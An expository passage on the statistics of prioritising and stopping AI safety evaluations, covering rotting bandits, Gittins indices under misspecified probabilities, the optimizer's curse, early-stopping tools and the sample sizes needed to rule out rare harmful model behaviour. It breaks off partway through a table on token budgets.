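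Suppose a team has ten slots. Attack A succeeds with probability 0.9 on its first use, and the probability drops by 0.1 with each use. Attack B always succeeds with probability 0.6. A team that knew this would use A three times and B seven times, for an expected total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 7 × 0.6 = 6.6 successes. A team that alternated would expect 6.5. Its regret is 0.1, the gap between its expected total and what it could have achieved if it had known the probabilities.

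*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) stresses that the comparison must be with the best mixture of options rather than the best single one. In the example, using B every time brings only 6.0, so the alternating team would seem to have nothing to improve if it were compared with that.

To estimate an attack's current success rate, a team has to decide how many recent results to average. Suppose the rate falls by 0.02 with each use. The average of the last five results overstates the chance that the next use succeeds by 0.06, and its random error can be as large as 0.22. The average of the last 25 overstates that chance by 0.26, but its random error is at most 0.10.

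The algorithm in *Rotting Bandits* averages over a fixed window of recent results. With *K* options and *T* slots, its regret grows roughly as *K*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). The 2018 paper's algorithm uses many windows. It compares the options on their latest result, then on their last two, then their last three, and so on. At each step it drops any option whose average is clearly below the best. When it reaches an option with too few results for the next comparison, it tries that option next. An option that has recently got worse fails a comparison over a short window before its good early results can hide the decline.

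This reduces the growth in regret to roughly √(*KT*), which is about the best possible even when success rates never change. With five options and 10,000 slots, the earlier expression gives about 790 lost successes and this one about 220, leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten slots, √(*KT*) is about 7, so the bound is almost useless to a team planning a few weeks of evaluations. It is more relevant to an automated search that makes thousands of attempts.

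Such a search may have an almost unlimited supply of new options, since a language model can keep writing new attacks. The team then has to decide when to replace an attack whose success rate is falling. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) shows that the difficulty depends on *ϱ*, the largest possible drop in an attack's success probability per use. If *ϱ* is below *T*^(−3/2), the decline is too slow to matter, and the regret of the best algorithms grows as √*T*. Above that threshold, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *ϱ*^(1/3) × *T*. With *T* = 1,000 attempts, the threshold is about 0.00003. A drop of 0.001 per use raises the regret from about 32 lost successes to about 100, again leaving out constants.

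A single large drop would make this measure very pessimistic. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (2024) instead uses the total decline over the whole search, *V*. Its algorithm estimates an option's reward by averaging recent results, adjusting how many it includes, and replaces the option when the estimate falls below a threshold. If good options are reasonably common, its regret grows roughly as *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). For 1,000 attempts with one drop of 0.1 and no other decline, that gives about 46, compared with 464 from the formula based on the largest drop.

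These results don't automatically carry over to decline with time, where an option gets worse whether or not anyone uses it. In the ten-slot example, a team that spends its first three slots on B loses nothing if A declines only with use, because A will still be at 0.9 afterwards. If A loses 0.1 in every slot regardless, it will have fallen to 0.6 by then, and the team can get at most 6.0 instead of 6.6. Exploring the wrong option first therefore lowers the achievable total more when the decline comes from time.

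Julien Seznec and colleagues showed in 2020 that one algorithm can achieve close to the lowest possible regret whether success rates decline with use or with time, without being told which applies. A team with few slots can sometimes find out by pausing an option and then trying it again. If its success rate has held steady, use was causing the decline and the team can safely save the option for later. But if time was the cause, the option will have lost some of its remaining value during the pause.

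## What happens when the success probabilities are wrong

A team that learns as it works still has to start with some belief about each item, and with only a few slots it may never gather enough results to correct a wrong one. Misspecification is a difference between the probabilities a team uses in a prioritisation rule and the true ones. The harm depends mostly on how the error changes what the team does. The team often loses little if the error only swaps two items in the order, but it can lose an item's entire value if the error makes it give up on that item.

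In the earlier example of repeated attempts at one item, the item was feasible with probability 0.5 and each attempt at a feasible item succeeded 30% of the time. The best plan was to stop after five failures, for an expected net value of 4.43. A team that puts the chance of feasibility at 0.4 stops after four failures, which lowers the expected net value to 4.33. A team that puts it at 0.1 values the first attempt at 0.6, less than the 1 deducted for each attempt, so it never starts and gets nothing.

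A team that overrates an item's chance of success soon sees the mistake in the results. If it underrates an item and never starts it, it never discovers the mistake, because an item with no slots produces no results.

### Testing in the wrong order

In the monitor example adapted from Scully and Terenin, the developer had a working monitor worth 10 and two untested designs, A with an index of 12 and B with an index of 13. Suppose B's true chance of passing is 0.16, not 0.20. Its true index is then 18 − 1/0.16 = 11.75, so the developer should start with A, for an expected value of

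0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (0.16 × 18 + 0.84 × 10 − 1) − 1 = 11.14.

A developer who still believes in 0.20 starts with B and gets

0.16 × 18 + 0.84 × (0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1) − 1 = 11.12.

The mistake lowers the expected value by only 0.02. As the proof of Weitzman's rule showed, the order affects the expected value only when both designs are good, and the loss is then the gap between their true indices. The expected loss here is therefore 0.5 × 0.16 × (12 − 11.75) = 0.02. An error that only just reverses the order does little harm because this gap is small.

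Larger errors can change which designs the developer tests at all. If B's true chance is 0.12, its index is 9.7, which is below the existing monitor's 10, so the developer should test only A. A developer who believes the chance is 0.20 wastes some effort on B and loses 0.16. If the true chance is 0.20, a developer who believes it is 0.12 never tests B and loses 0.40. The two errors are the same size, but leaving out a good design loses more than twice as much as testing a poor one.

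*Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (Banihashem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit on such losses. It assumes that every prize lies between 0 and 1, and that the searcher's probability of a prize below any given level is wrong by at most *ε*. With *n* boxes, using Weitzman's rule with these probabilities loses at most 2*nε* compared with using it with the true ones.

The proof changes one box at a time while keeping the order and the stopping values fixed. If a prize rises, the searcher's final payoff rises by no more than the prize does. An error of *ε* in one box's probabilities therefore changes the expected payoff by at most *ε*, and errors in all the boxes change it by at most *nε*. The mistaken indices are optimal for the boxes the searcher imagines. Moving from the imagined boxes to the real ones can lower the payoff from the mistaken indices by up to *nε* and raise the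 payoff from the correct ones by up to *nε*, so the gap between them is at most 2*nε*.

In the monitor example, only B's probability is wrong, by 0.04, and the largest prize is 18. The limit on the loss is 2 × 0.04 × 18 = 1.44, far above the actual loss of 0.02. But the limit grows with the largest prize, so it gives little reassurance to a team looking for rare and very serious dangers. If a finding would be worth 1,000 and the test costs 5, a team will skip the test if it puts the chance at 0.1% but run it if it puts the chance at 1%. Few evaluators could confidently say which figure is closer to the truth.

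### Setting jobs aside just before they finish

For jobs of unknown length, the Gittins index compared the expected time spent on a trial with the chance of finishing during it. Scheduling researchers often turn this ratio over. If a job is still unfinished after *y* hours, the rank of running it for up to *q* more hours is

*R*(*q*, *y*) = P(it finishes within *q* more hours) / E[time it uses, up to *q* hours].

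The scheduler runs the job with the highest rank for the length of time that gives that rank, then chooses again.

*Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling* (Moseley, Newman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule can fail badly when the predicted lengths are only slightly too short. Suppose a team has ten agent runs and one machine. It predicts that each run takes 1 hour with probability 0.9 and 100 hours with probability 0.1. The short runs actually take 1.01 hours, which is 36 seconds longer than predicted.

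1. At the start, giving a run one hour has a rank of 0.9/1 = 0.9. Running it to completion has a rank of 1/(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.09. The team therefore gives each run one hour.
2. After ten hours, no run has finished. According to the predictions, any run that is still going after an hour must be a long one with 99 hours left, so its rank drops to about 0.01.
3. All ten runs now look the same, so the team completes them in an arbitrary order. About nine of them need only another 36 seconds, but many will wait behind a run that needs 99 hours.

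With the true lengths, the team would give each run 1.01 hours, finish all the short ones and leave the long ones until last. To extend the example to *n* runs, Moseley and colleagues make a run long with probability 1/*n* and give long runs *n*² hours. With the same error of 36 seconds, the average finishing times are:

| Number of runs | Using the predicted lengths | Using the true lengths | Ratio |
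|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.5 hours | 20.4 hours | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5,150 hours | 201 hours | 26 |

The ratio keeps growing with the number of runs, and making the error smaller doesn't help. An error of one second would do nearly as much damage, because the team would still switch away from each short run before it finished.

Evaluators make a similar mistake when they cap an agent's tokens just below what a successful run needs.

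### Running each job a little longer

Moseley and colleagues propose a repair called Robust Gittins. The scheduler still calculates the trial periods and their order from the predictions, but it lengthens every trial period by a factor *α*. In the example, *α* = 1.01 is enough to finish all the short runs.

To say how well this works, they need a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Two distributions of job length, *D* and *D*′, are *α*-close if, for every length *x*,

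(1/*α*) × P(*D* > *αx*) ≤ P(*D*′ > *x*) ≤ *α* × P(*D* > *x*/*α*).

A predicted distribution is *α*-close to the true one if it gives the chance that a job lasts longer than any given time to within a factor of *α*, after allowing the time itself to be wrong by a factor of *α*. The errors are proportional because a one-minute error matters much less for an hour-long job than for a one-second job. If every predicted distribution is *α*-close to the true one, Robust Gittins has an expected total finishing time of at most *α*⁶ times the best possible.

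The proof first shows that the longer trial periods make Robust Gittins worse by at most a factor of *α*³ than the ordinary Gittins rule would be on jobs that follow the predictions exactly. Second, the ordinary rule is optimal on those imaginary jobs, so it does at least as well there as Robust Gittins would if given the true distributions as its predictions. Third, closeness is symmetric, so the first step also holds with the true and predicted distributions swapped, which contributes another factor of *α*³.

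The sixth power makes the guarantee weak unless the predictions are good. The guarantee allows a total 6% above the best possible when *α* is 1.01, 77% above when *α* is 1.1, and 64 times the best possible when *α* is 2. The measure is also very sensitive to long jobs that the team has overlooked. If a team thinks no run can last more than 10 hours, but 1% of runs last 200 hours, *α* must be at least 20. To choose *α*, the team also has to know roughly how wrong its predictions are.

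Some rules work without modification even when the probabilities are slightly wrong. If jobs become more likely to finish the longer they have been running, it is optimal to do the job with the shortest expected length first. Moseley and colleagues point out that this rule uses only averages, which small errors barely change. They also describe an earlier method by Scully and Harchol-Balter for schedulers that don't know exactly how long each job has run, which similarly avoids dropping jobs too early. *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (2026) studies a "shifted empirical Gittins" rule for queues where new jobs keep arriving.

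The *α*⁶ guarantee assumes one machine, all jobs present at the start, and no penalty for switching between them. Every job in this model finishes eventually, so dropping one too early only delays it. But if an item declines while it waits, the team may lose it for good.

### When the rate of decline is unknown

A team may know an item's expected value today but not what it will be next week. In the earlier example with two slots, item A's chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and item B's fell from 0.6 to 0.2. Each was worth 10 if it succeeded, so the team did best to serve B first.

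Now suppose the team knows only that B's later chance is somewhere between 0 and 0.6. Serving B first gives 6 + 8 = 14 whatever the answer. Serving A first gives between 9 and 15:

| B's chance in slot 2 | B first | A first | Loss from serving B first | Loss from serving A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

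The last two columns show the regret from each choice. Serving B first has a maximum regret of 1, while serving A first has a maximum regret of 5. A team that follows the minimax regret rule chooses the plan with the smaller maximum, so it serves B first. It can lower the maximum expected regret to 0.83 by choosing at random, with a one-in-six chance of serving A first.

The item with the less certain future shouldn't always go first. If A's later chance could also be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, serving B first could lose 7 and serving A first could lose 6, so the rule now favours A. The answer depends only on the ends of the ranges, which are often what a team knows least about. A team that can say how likely the different values are would do better to use the averages.

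Sometimes the team has no reason to spend time estimating how fast B declines. For example, if the list also includes item C, worth 8 in either slot, serving A and then C gives 17, while no plan that includes B can give more than 15.

In *Restless and Uncertain*, Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021) apply minimax regret to restless bandits (items that change whether or not anyone works on them) when the planner knows only a range for each probability. They prove that a policy based on a single guess for each probability can have a maximum regret that exceeds the lowest achievable by any factor.

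One of their test problems shows how arbitrary a single guess can be. It has three types of item, and working on an item that is in its good state keeps it there with an unknown probability. That probability lies between 0 and 1 for type U, 0.05 and 0.90 for type V, and 0.10 and 0.95 for type W. A planner who assumes the lowest values ranks the types W, V, U. The midpoints give W, U, V, and the highest values give U, W, V. Each of these orders is a poor choice for some possible values of the true probabilities.

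Their algorithm treats planning as a game. One player looks for a policy with low regret, and an opponent picks probabilities from within the ranges to make that regret high. Each player repeatedly expands its set of options with the best reply to the other's current strategy, until neither can improve much. The result is usually a random mixture of policies, as in the example with A and B.

Killian and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated problems, including one based on a real programme that chooses which mothers to contact each week to keep them listening to automated health messages. On that problem, the algorithm's maximum regret was about half that of the best simpler policy. The comparison policies included ones that assumed the lowest, middle or highest value in each range. Because the true worst case is hard to find, the researchers measured regret against the best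 policy they had found, under the worst probabilities their search could produce.

### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious approach is to judge each plan by the least it could deliver. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to this method, starts with the set of probabilities that are plausible given the data, such as those within a small distance of the observed averages. It then looks for the policy that does best when the true probabilities are the worst in that set.

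Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. Suppose a team has one slot and two candidate items, one certainly worth 5 and the other worth anything from 4 to 12. A team planning for the worst case would choose the certain item, because 5 is more than 4, but it could give up as much as 7 by doing so. A team using minimax regret would choose the other item, because it could give up at most 1.

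In *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, Kim and Lim apply worst-case planning to the problem that the Gittins index solves. They imagine an opponent, "nature", that changes the reward probabilities to hurt the decision-maker. Moseley and colleagues explain that nature incurs a penalty, which grows as the probabilities move further from the decision-maker's original model. Without such a penalty, nature could make every item fail.

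Planning for the worst-case probabilities makes the items depend on one another, even if they were independent before, because the most harmful change to one item's probabilities can depend on what else the team could work on. Scoring each item separately is then no longer enough to find the best policy. Kim and Lim propose a robust Gittins index as a practical substitute and test it on choosing between web page designs. When the original model was wrong, the robust index earned more than the ordinary one, and its results varied much less.

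*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) describes a related index by Caro and Gupta, which compares an item at its worst plausible probabilities with an alternative whose payoff is certain. Serving the item with the highest index isn't optimal against an opponent that plans for the whole list, but the paper shows it is optimal under a different criterion.

The two monitor designs show that a worst-case index can favour the option with the larger possible loss. Suppose A's chance of passing is between 0.48 and 0.52, and B's is between 0.16 and 0.24. Using the lowest values, A's index is 11.92 and B's is 11.75, so a developer planning for the worst would start with A. But starting with A can lose up to 0.22 compared with the best order, whereas starting with B can lose at most 0.03.

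A robust index penalises uncertain items, while the ordinary Gittins index gives them a bonus because the team can reuse whatever works. A penalty makes more sense when the team can use an item only once or doubts its whole model of how results predict future success. Few pre-release evaluations can be reused many times, so the case for a large bonus is usually weak.

### Why the top-ranked item disappoints

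Even when estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, a team that ranks items by estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

Suppose three evaluations are all truly worth 0 and the team's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a team that picks the evaluation with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 evaluations, the gap rises to about 2.

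The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the original paper, give these figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, measured in standard deviations of the error:

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
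| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 for a gap of 1. Even a team that usually chooses correctly will therefore overestimate what it will get.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million.

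Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the team knew before making it. Suppose the true values of evaluations vary around an average *m* with variance *τ*², and an estimate *x* has an error with variance *σ*². If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average, which statisticians call shrinking. The previous section's rule for unknown success rates already does this. It gives a method that has worked three times out of three an estimated 0.8 chance of success instead of 1.

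If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same average, shrinking them leaves the ranking unchanged. It can still show that the top item is not worth running. When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can change too. Suppose evaluations are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2:

| Evaluation | First estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight *w* | Corrected estimate |
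|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test, quick guess | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Familiar test, careful estimate | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.4 |

The team should expect more from the familiar test, even though the new one looks better at first. If a slot is worth 7 elsewhere, the team should give one only to the familiar test. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same problem in hiring, where a fixed pass mark on raw scores lets in too many candidates from the group whose scores are noisier. Correcting for the noise reverses this effect.

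Shrinking estimates works well only if the average and spread are well chosen. If most evaluations are worth about 5 but a few are worth 500, the bell-curve formula will pull a correct estimate of 500 far down. A team should be careful about applying the formula to tests for catastrophic risks, where a few rare cases may account for most of the value.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes disappointment from regret. Suppose a team chooses an item it estimated at 10, the item's true value is 7, and the best item on the list was worth 8. The team's disappointment is 3, the shortfall from its estimate, and its regret is 1, the value it lost by not choosing the best item.

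The best correction depends on whether the team wants to choose the best option or predict how well it will do. In simulated experiments comparing treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected averages were the best guide to which treatment to choose whenever the treatments really differed. Cross-fitting, which keeps the data used to choose the winner separate from the data used to estimate its effect, was better at predicting how well the winner would do when the treatments were similar. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, and a team may then be unable to tell whether the winner is better than what it already has.

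Their basic model gives every treatment the same amount of random variation, so it supports using uncorrected estimates to rank equally noisy items, but not to rank a quick guess against a careful estimate. A team that tells managers what its chosen evaluations will achieve should correct the figures whether or not the estimates are equally noisy.

### Gittins scheduling with estimated distributions

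The worst cases in these proofs are artificial, so it is useful to know how a Gittins rule performs with distributions estimated from real data. In *Efficient Serving of LLM Applications with Probabilistic Demand Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a scheduler called Hermes for applications that combine several calls to a language model with other tools, such as one that writes code, runs it and then corrects it. Nobody knows in advance how long a request will take.

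Hermes draws on about 1,000 earlier runs of each application. It records how long each step took and how often one step led to another, then simulates many possible runs to estimate the distribution of the total time. Hermes updates the estimate as a new run proceeds, since a long input to one step, for example, may predict a long output.

Hermes uses these estimates to rank the requests by the Gittins rule. In one case, a fact-checking application had a shorter expected time than a code-writing application. The Gittins rule still ranked the code-writing application first because it had a 16% chance of finishing within nine seconds, compared with 0.3% for the fact-checking application.

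On a single graphics processor with 300 requests, Hermes reduced the average completion time by 77% compared with vLLM, a widely used system that serves requests in order of arrival, and by 67% compared with a system that divides capacity fairly between users. Neither system prioritises short jobs, so large gains are not surprising. Hermes also loads some models and tools before a run needs them, which may account for part of the improvement.

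Liu and colleagues also tested Hermes without the updates during each run, and the average completion time was 15% higher. Without the Gittins rule as well, it was 47.5% higher. A version that knew each request's actual demands in advance was less than 10% faster than Hermes. Somewhat inaccurate distributions were therefore still much better than none.

Few evaluation teams will have 1,000 earlier runs of the same kind, but a developer that runs thousands of similar agent tasks might. It could check its estimates in the same way, by replaying old runs and comparing the schedule based on its estimates with one based on the true lengths.

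### When only successes count

A team can have accurate probabilities for the wrong event. The standard Gittins rule for scheduling uses the chance that a job will end soon, whether it ends in success or failure. If only successes matter, the rule gives too much priority to jobs that are likely to fail quickly.

Yao, Paolieri and Golubchik (2022), in *Scheduling to Optimize Sojourn Time of Successful Jobs*, study this problem for the training of machine-learning models, where a team often stops an unpromising run at a checkpoint. They give an example with two jobs:

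| Job | Early failure | Success | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 1 hour, probability 0.25 | After 10 hours, probability 0.75 | 7.75 hours |
| 2 | After 3 hours, probability 0.6 | After 6 hours, probability 0.4 | 4.2 hours |

Under the Gittins rule, job 1 runs for an hour. If it hasn't failed by then, job 2 runs next and job 1 resumes afterwards. This gives an average finishing time of 10 hours for successful jobs. Running the job with the shorter expected length first gives 9.75 hours. The best plan runs job 1 to the end and then job 2, giving 9.1 hours, because job 1 is much more likely to succeed. These averages count cases with no successes as zero. Excluding those cases raises all three by the same proportion, to 11.8, 11.5 and 10.7 hours.

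Yao and colleagues prove that, with one machine and all the jobs present at the start, the best schedule never interrupts a job. Suppose a schedule starts a job, leaves it and returns later. Moving the early part of that job to just before its final part lets the jobs in between finish sooner. If the interrupted job succeeds, it finishes at the same time as before. If it fails, it may fail later, but failures don't count towards the objective.

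On a long list, the best order approaches a ranking by expected length divided by the chance of success, lowest first. Job 1 takes 7.75/0.75 = 10.3 hours per success and job 2 takes 4.2/0.4 = 10.5, so job 1 goes first. When all successes are worth the same, ranking by expected value per slot gives the same order.

Evaluators have to decide which outcomes are useful to them before they choose between these rules. If they are looking for one working attack to show to a developer, failed attempts have little value in themselves, and ranking by hours per success is suitable. If they need an answer on each of several possible dangers, a careful test that finds nothing also gives them an answer, and the ordinary Gittins rule is the better choice.

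## Spending less on each evaluation without missing rare dangers

Stopping and index rules can also save effort within a single evaluation. Evaluators usually plan the same number of runs for every task, although the results for some tasks are clear after a few runs and others are still uncertain after many. The savings can be very large when the goal is an average score or a ranking, but they are smaller and riskier when the goal is to find something a model does once in a thousand runs.

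### Stopping when a score is precise enough

In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that ends parts of an evaluation early. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method, which relies on credible intervals. A 97% credible interval is a range that, given the results so far, contains the true success rate with probability 97%. The tool works as follows:

1. For each task, optstop keeps an interval based on repeated runs. When the interval is narrower than a chosen width, optstop stops repeating that task.
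2. It keeps another interval for the average success rate over a group of tasks, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark. When this interval is narrow enough, optstop ends the whole group and skips any tasks it has not reached.
3. If an interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, optstop stops anyway, because further trials would add little.
4. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. It also applies a stricter test of whether the interval has stopped shrinking. Both changes keep the trials going for longer, in case a rare success turns up.

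Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each run ten times, for about 2,000 trials, and the target width was five percentage points. Pilditch ran all the trials while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The scores at those stopping points differed from the final scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Savings averaged 95% for continuous scores but 73% for pass/fail scores, because a pass or fail carries less information than a partial mark.

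Optstop saves less when fewer trials are planned in the first place. Most of the uncertainty disappeared within the first 200 to 400 of the 2,000 trials. In the best pass/fail setting, optstop stopped after about 320 trials. If the evaluators had planned two repetitions per task instead of ten, stopping there would have saved only 20%. In the worst pass/fail setting, which needed about 820 trials, it would have saved nothing. AISI points out that cutting even a few trials can still save a lot when each one is long and expensive.

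None of the nine settings tested the safeguard for rare successes, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, the safeguard in this simulation applied to estimates below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would be above that default, so optstop might still have stopped too soon. Evaluators who care about rare successes should consider raising the threshold.

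Two other features make optstop less suitable for finding rare dangers. In the continuous settings, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 trials, leaving at least 58 of the 200 tasks untried. Skipping tasks hardly affects an average, but an untried task could be the only one that reveals a danger. For pass/fail scores, the model behind the group estimate keeps each task's success rate at or above 0.25% to keep the calculation stable, so it cannot represent a rate of 0.1%.

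A narrow interval can also miss the true rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) offers an alternative whose intervals keep their error guarantee no matter when evaluators stop testing.

### Finding the best configuration

A developer choosing between many combinations of model, prompt and settings doesn't need a precise score for each one. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, apply the Gittins index to this problem. Their method, GittinsEval, treats each combination, or configuration, as an item:

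1. It starts with a bell-curve belief about each configuration's average score, typically centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2.
2. It tests one configuration on a small batch of questions and updates the belief. If the configuration gets seven out of eight right, the estimate rises to 0.71 and the standard deviation falls to 0.13.
3. It calculates each configuration's Gittins index from this belief and the cost of further tests.
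4. The next batch goes to the unfinished configuration with the highest index. Testing stops when the highest index belongs to a configuration that has completed the whole benchmark.
5. At any point, a separate rule recommends the configuration with the highest estimate after subtracting one standard deviation.

Suppose a second configuration has answered 28 of 40 questions correctly. Its estimate is 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so its score under the recommendation rule is 0.67 − 0.07 = 0.60, while the first configuration's is 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58. GittinsEval therefore recommends the second for now, even though the first has the higher estimate.

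Xie and colleagues tested the method on existing results, including 122 configurations on 1,000 mathematics questions and 1,500 configurations on each of 57 academic subjects. It often recommended the best configuration, or one almost as good, at 1–2% of the cost of running every configuration on every question. The stopping rule usually ended testing at 1–10% of that cost. However, the team had used the same benchmarks to choose the setting that balances cost against quality. Two rival methods sometimes did better on subjects with few questions.

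The choice of what to test next and when to stop is provably optimal if the beliefs and errors follow the assumed bell curves, the configurations are independent, and the developer recommends only a configuration that has completed the benchmark. The proof applies to exact indices, but the software uses close approximations. The near-zero regret at 1–2% of the cost is an experimental result that the proof does not cover, because it came from recommendations made before any configuration had finished. Independence is also doubtful, since the 1,500 configurations came from just 15 models with 100 prompts each.

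Little of this saving applies to a search for rare dangers. GittinsEval assumes that each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Even after 1,000 harmless replies, its estimate of the rate of harm would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, too large to separate a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. GittinsEval could help evaluators find the strongest of several attacks if the attacks succeed often enough for their averages to differ.

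### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

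The table shows how many clean trials it takes to rule out different rates. It assumes $10 per trial, roughly the average cost of a long hacking run in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | $30 million |

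Even the last row can matter, because a model that gives a harmful reply to one query in a million will do so about once a day if it receives a million queries a day.

A stopping rule designed for average scores can end testing far too early by this standard. If every success rate is assumed equally likely at the start, a 97% interval becomes narrower than five percentage points after about 70 clean trials. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time would pass all 70 about half the time. Multiplying the interval's width by five, as optstop's safeguard does, increases the number of clean trials required to about 350, which the same model would pass only 3% of the time.

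The trials must also be independent. With 200 tasks and ten clean repetitions of each, the bound appears to be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the repetitions add nothing and the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. Repeating tasks helps to detect behaviour that varies from run to run, but detecting behaviour that depends on the situation requires more varied tasks.

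A perfect record is also hard to achieve for models that meet the target. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a model with a true rate of 0.5% would have 299 clean trials in a row only about 22% of the time. Most models at half the permitted rate would therefore need further trials to show that they are under the limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes that existing safety benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of a 1% harm rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3.

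### Making rare behaviour easier to find

Most tests of harmful replies ask each question once or a few times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) asked five small open models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each question, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The increase may partly reflect errors by the model that judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe replies would flag at least one reply to 63% of questions even if every reply were safe.

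Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose harmful replies have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the unsafe version, so that each has a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing none.

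The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and this saving applies to rare harms. But evaluators need access to the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gives each word, which outside testers often lack. The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harm as the original, or the estimate can be too low. The experiments covered only single replies, so they do not show whether the method works for agents that take thousands of steps.

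Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability *p* that each prompt produces a harmful reply, then use the ten most dangerous prompts to predict the worst one in a much larger set. In their model, −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful reply 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time, so −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

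Jones and colleagues tested Claude models from 2024, using results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a severe risk. The method also relies on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the test, and on attackers not adapting.

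### What small token budgets hide

Fewer trials save money without changing what happens in each one. A cap on tokens can change the result itself, as AISI's work on agents' token budgets showed. The study behind its broader findings, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covered seven benchmarks and up to 12 models from 2025 and 2026. On five of the benchmarks, the researchers compared the largest budget in common use with a bigger one:

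| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
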